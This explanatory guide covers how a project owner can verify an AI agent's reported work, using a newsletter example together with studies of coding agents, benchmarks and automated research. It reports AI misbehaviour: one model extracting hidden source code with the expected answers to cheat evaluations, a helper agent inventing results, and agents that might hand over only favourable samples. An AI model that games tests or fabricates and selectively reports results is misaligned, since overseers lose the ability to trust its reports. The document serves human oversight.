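For work with many similar parts, she can check a random sample. Suppose the agent reports 400 new sign-ups. She opens the mailing-list service and confirms that it holds 400 new addresses with no duplicates. She then numbers them, draws 40 at random, checks each one and finds that all 40 belong to people who asked for the newsletter.

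If a share *p* of the sign-ups were false, the chance that a sample of *n* would contain none of them is roughly

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If she checks a random sample of 40 from the 400 sign-ups and finds none false, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 27 of the 400, or about 7 per cent, are false. If 28 were false, a sample of 40 would miss all of them less than 5 per cent of the time. An approximation that ignores the size of the list gives a slightly higher limit of about 7.2 per cent.

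| Sign-ups checked, all real | Most that could still be false, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 102 of 400 (26%) |
| 20 | 54 of 400 (14%) |
| 40 | 27 of 400 (7%) |
| 100 | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |

These are upper limits, so the true number may well be zero. Ten checks are enough to expose a report that is mostly invented, and they take perhaps 15 minutes. Going from 40 checks to 100 more than doubles the work to rule out another 17 false sign-ups, which is probably worthwhile only if the sponsors pay per person.

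The calculation works only if the owner draws the sample herself. If the agent supplies 40 examples, it may choose the 40 it is sure of, and she would learn nothing about the other 360. She also needs a check that a false sign-up would fail. A click on a confirmation link is decent evidence of a real person unless the agent controls some of the addresses, so she might write to a few of the 40 and see who answers.

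If one of the 40 turns out to be false, the limit rises to about 11 per cent, or 43 sign-ups, but the reason for the error matters more than the percentage. If the address was mistyped, that is an ordinary error and she can stop checking. If the agent made it up, she should check the whole list and anything else in the report that relies on the agent's word.

Sampling is the wrong method where a single false claim would do serious harm. If the agent reports that it has removed everyone who asked to leave the list, a sample of 40 could easily miss one person who is still on it and has already complained twice. The owner should check every such claim and sample only where a few errors wouldn't matter much.

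## Checking whether meeting the criteria achieved the goal

Even if every figure in the agent's report is right, the newsletter owner doesn't know whether the work achieved her goal. The best evidence on how often work meets its criteria but misses the goal comes from programming, where tests serve as the agent's written criteria and the people who run a project can judge separately whether they want the result.

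### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes written by agents. Maintainers decide what goes into a software project. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the review covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change, and asked them to accept it or request improvements, as they would in their ordinary work.

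METR also slipped in 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR measured the agents against that figure instead of against 100 per cent:

adjusted score = share of changes accepted / 0.68

A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the models' scores on the automated tests were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the adjustment for inconsistent reviewers.

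The existence of the gap is more certain than its size. The sample had only 47 human-written changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a single strict reviewer could account for much of the difference between projects.

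Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests mainly because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code in the project, or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code didn't fix the problem. With later Claude models, more of the rejections were about code quality alone. An untidy fix may still give the user what she asked for, so METR also used a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

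The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems, so METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The maintainers also couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. Other conditions favoured the agents, since METR removed their leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current agents.

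### What is known about newer agents

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models. METR's *Notes*, where the original appeared, had listed no follow-up by late November 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, along with the conditions a solution must meet before they would accept it. A solution that fails any essential condition scores zero.

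In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 per cent on version 1.1, according to LLM Reference, a site that copies Cognition's results. The scoring differs slightly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent found solutions unfairly on the internet. Agents seem to be getting better at meeting maintainers' standards, but the tasks are deliberately hard, and tests and language models apply the maintainers' conditions, so we can't use the scores to work out how far METR's gap has closed.

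A maintainer's approval is also only a proxy for whether a change achieved its goal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes in which coding agents had tried to fix performance problems. Nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. In 17 of the 28 cases that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. A rejection doesn't always mean that a change failed, either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which inspected 717 agent changes by hand, warns that a project may reject a change because of how it organises its work. A maintainer who wants a faster program should therefore time it before and after the change.

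### Research that didn't answer the question

Tests for open-ended work are harder to write, and an agent can do a lot of competent, honest work on such tasks without achieving much. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The second was how a model that works on tables of data could detect that new data differ from the expected data.

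An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. The researchers who ran the study scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. In the second paper, the agent had tried a handful of signals for detecting changed data. When none worked, it argued that no such signal would. The researcher who reviewed the paper called this "a huge leap".

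Dishonesty doesn't explain the failure. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. In five cases a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents even supplied a script to reproduce every result, whereas Ding and colleagues found that only 38 per cent of 24 automated research systems released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. A project owner could have verified the agents' whole report and still had no answer to her question.

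A separate reviewer model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In effect, they replaced the goal of answering the question with the easier goal of avoiding false statements. Both agents stopped before using half of their model budget.

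Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent used up its model budget in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the design. But twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand gave a median 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the outcome was not certain in advance. The researchers could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

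### How the rule for counting success changes the result

Even when everyone agrees on what happened, the result can depend on what counts as a success. METR often summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

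| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

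METR's study of maintainers shows a similar effect without any cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests, but only about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. These estimates are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length.

The newsletter owner should therefore settle such rules before she sees the figures. Her criteria sheet already excludes extra opens from sending the same issue twice. If an unexpected case turns up, such as security software that opens every email automatically, she can count regular readers with and without the affected addresses. If the counts are 520 and 505, the choice hardly matters. If they are 520 and 410, she can't tell much about the agent's work until she finds out which addresses belong to people.

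### When the yardstick is too strict

A failed check can mislead as much as a passed one. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark the company had recommended and a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Experienced engineers, five to each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

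Some tests required details that were not in the instructions, so they rejected working code. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, at least a tenth of all tasks were broken ones that the models still passed.

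*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, reports that the strongest systems fail less than 1 per cent of correctly graded tasks. Its first audit missed 39 faulty tasks, which were found only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it. This problem was less common in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one, though METR hadn't chosen those changes at random.

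Whether a check is too strict can also depend on whose goal it serves. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Both currently print to the same place, so a user would notice no difference. The solution still fails the maintainer's conditions, because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. This check is too strict for the user's purposes but reasonable for a maintainer who has to look after the code for years.

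Lu and colleagues check whether criteria are too strict by having each task's author write a valid solution that differs from the expected one and seeing whether it fails. The newsletter owner can check her target of 600 regular readers the same way. If she would rather have 560 readers who regularly buy from her sponsors than 600 who never do, missing the target doesn't prove that the work failed.

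### Working out what the agent's work achieved

On 30 June, the newsletter has 520 regular readers, up from 400 three months earlier. The agent had predicted that its work would add 200. It reports a rise of 30 per cent, which matches the records.

Some of those readers would have come anyway. Suppose the newsletter gained 10 to 50 regular readers a quarter, and 30 on average, before the owner hired the agent.

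| | Regular readers |
|---|---|
| At the start | 400 |
| After three months | 520 |
| Increase | 120 |
| Expected without the agent | 30 |
| Due to the agent's work | 90 |
| Predicted by the agent | 200 |

The work brought in 90 readers, 45 per cent of the 200 predicted. The figure could be as low as 70 if the quarter would have been unusually good without the work, or as high as 110 if it would have been unusually bad, but even 110 is far short of the prediction. The shortfall matters for deciding whether to continue. If the agent cost $900, she paid $10 for each extra reader, compared with the $4.50 that the prediction implied and the $7.50 she would calculate by crediting the agent with the whole increase.

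#### Finding a fair comparison

Past growth is a rough guide, because the season or a mention in the local paper could have changed it. A group that went through the same months without receiving the work is a better one. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, got such a group by chance when a US government directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Hua compared 297 developers who had been using the model with 8,908 who had used the weaker Opus 4.8 throughout.

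Fable 5 scores about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, but access to it raised the share of developers' changes that were merged, or added to a project, within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to +4.3). The result depends heavily on the comparison group. When Hua pooled the changes from seven days in July and August, those made with Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 points more often than those made with Fable 5. When he compared changes within the same developer and project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points, which could be chance.

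Fable 5 may still have been more useful despite these results, because merging was a weak outcome to measure. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95 per cent had been merged by the same people who wrote them, and more than nine in ten changes were already being merged before Fable 5 arrived. Hua's method is more useful to the newsletter owner than the result. The owner can create a comparison group by sending the agent's new welcome email to a random half of new subscribers and the old one to the rest.

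If her list is small, she may not learn much from the test. If 30 of 100 people become regular readers after the new email and 20 of 100 after the old one, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to +22. She could run the test longer or accept that she won't know whether the new email works better.

#### Looking beyond the target

The owner should also look at a measure the agent wasn't trying to raise, such as the number of replies. Suppose 48 people replied to the last four issues before the work began and 52 replied to the latest four. If the new readers replied as often as the old ones, she would expect about 62. The new readers may be less interested, but chance could easily produce a shortfall of that size. She could watch the replies for another few months before drawing a conclusion.

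#### Waiting for problems to appear

Some code changes that projects accept later turn out to need fixing. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked agents' and people's code changes from 2025 for 30 days after projects accepted them. In that time, 3.7 per cent of the agents' changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3 per cent of people's changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95 per cent interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes came after the first week, so a check at seven days would have missed them.

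The owner should count her regular readers again at the end of September. By then, some of the 520 may have lost interest, and people who joined in late June will have had time to become regular readers. If she waits much longer, too much else will have changed for her to tell what the agent contributed.

#### Asking the people affected

METR learned why code that passed its tests was still unacceptable by asking the people who would have to maintain it. The newsletter's owner should likewise write to some new readers, some long-time readers and some who have left, choosing them at random herself. It's better to ask what they did with the last issue than whether they like the newsletter, since people tend to be polite.

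She should also check whether any readers left. Her readership could have grown from 400 to 520 because 120 people joined and nobody left, or because 220 joined and 100 of the original readers left. The agent's report would be true in both cases, but if she had wanted to keep those 100 readers, only the first would be a success.
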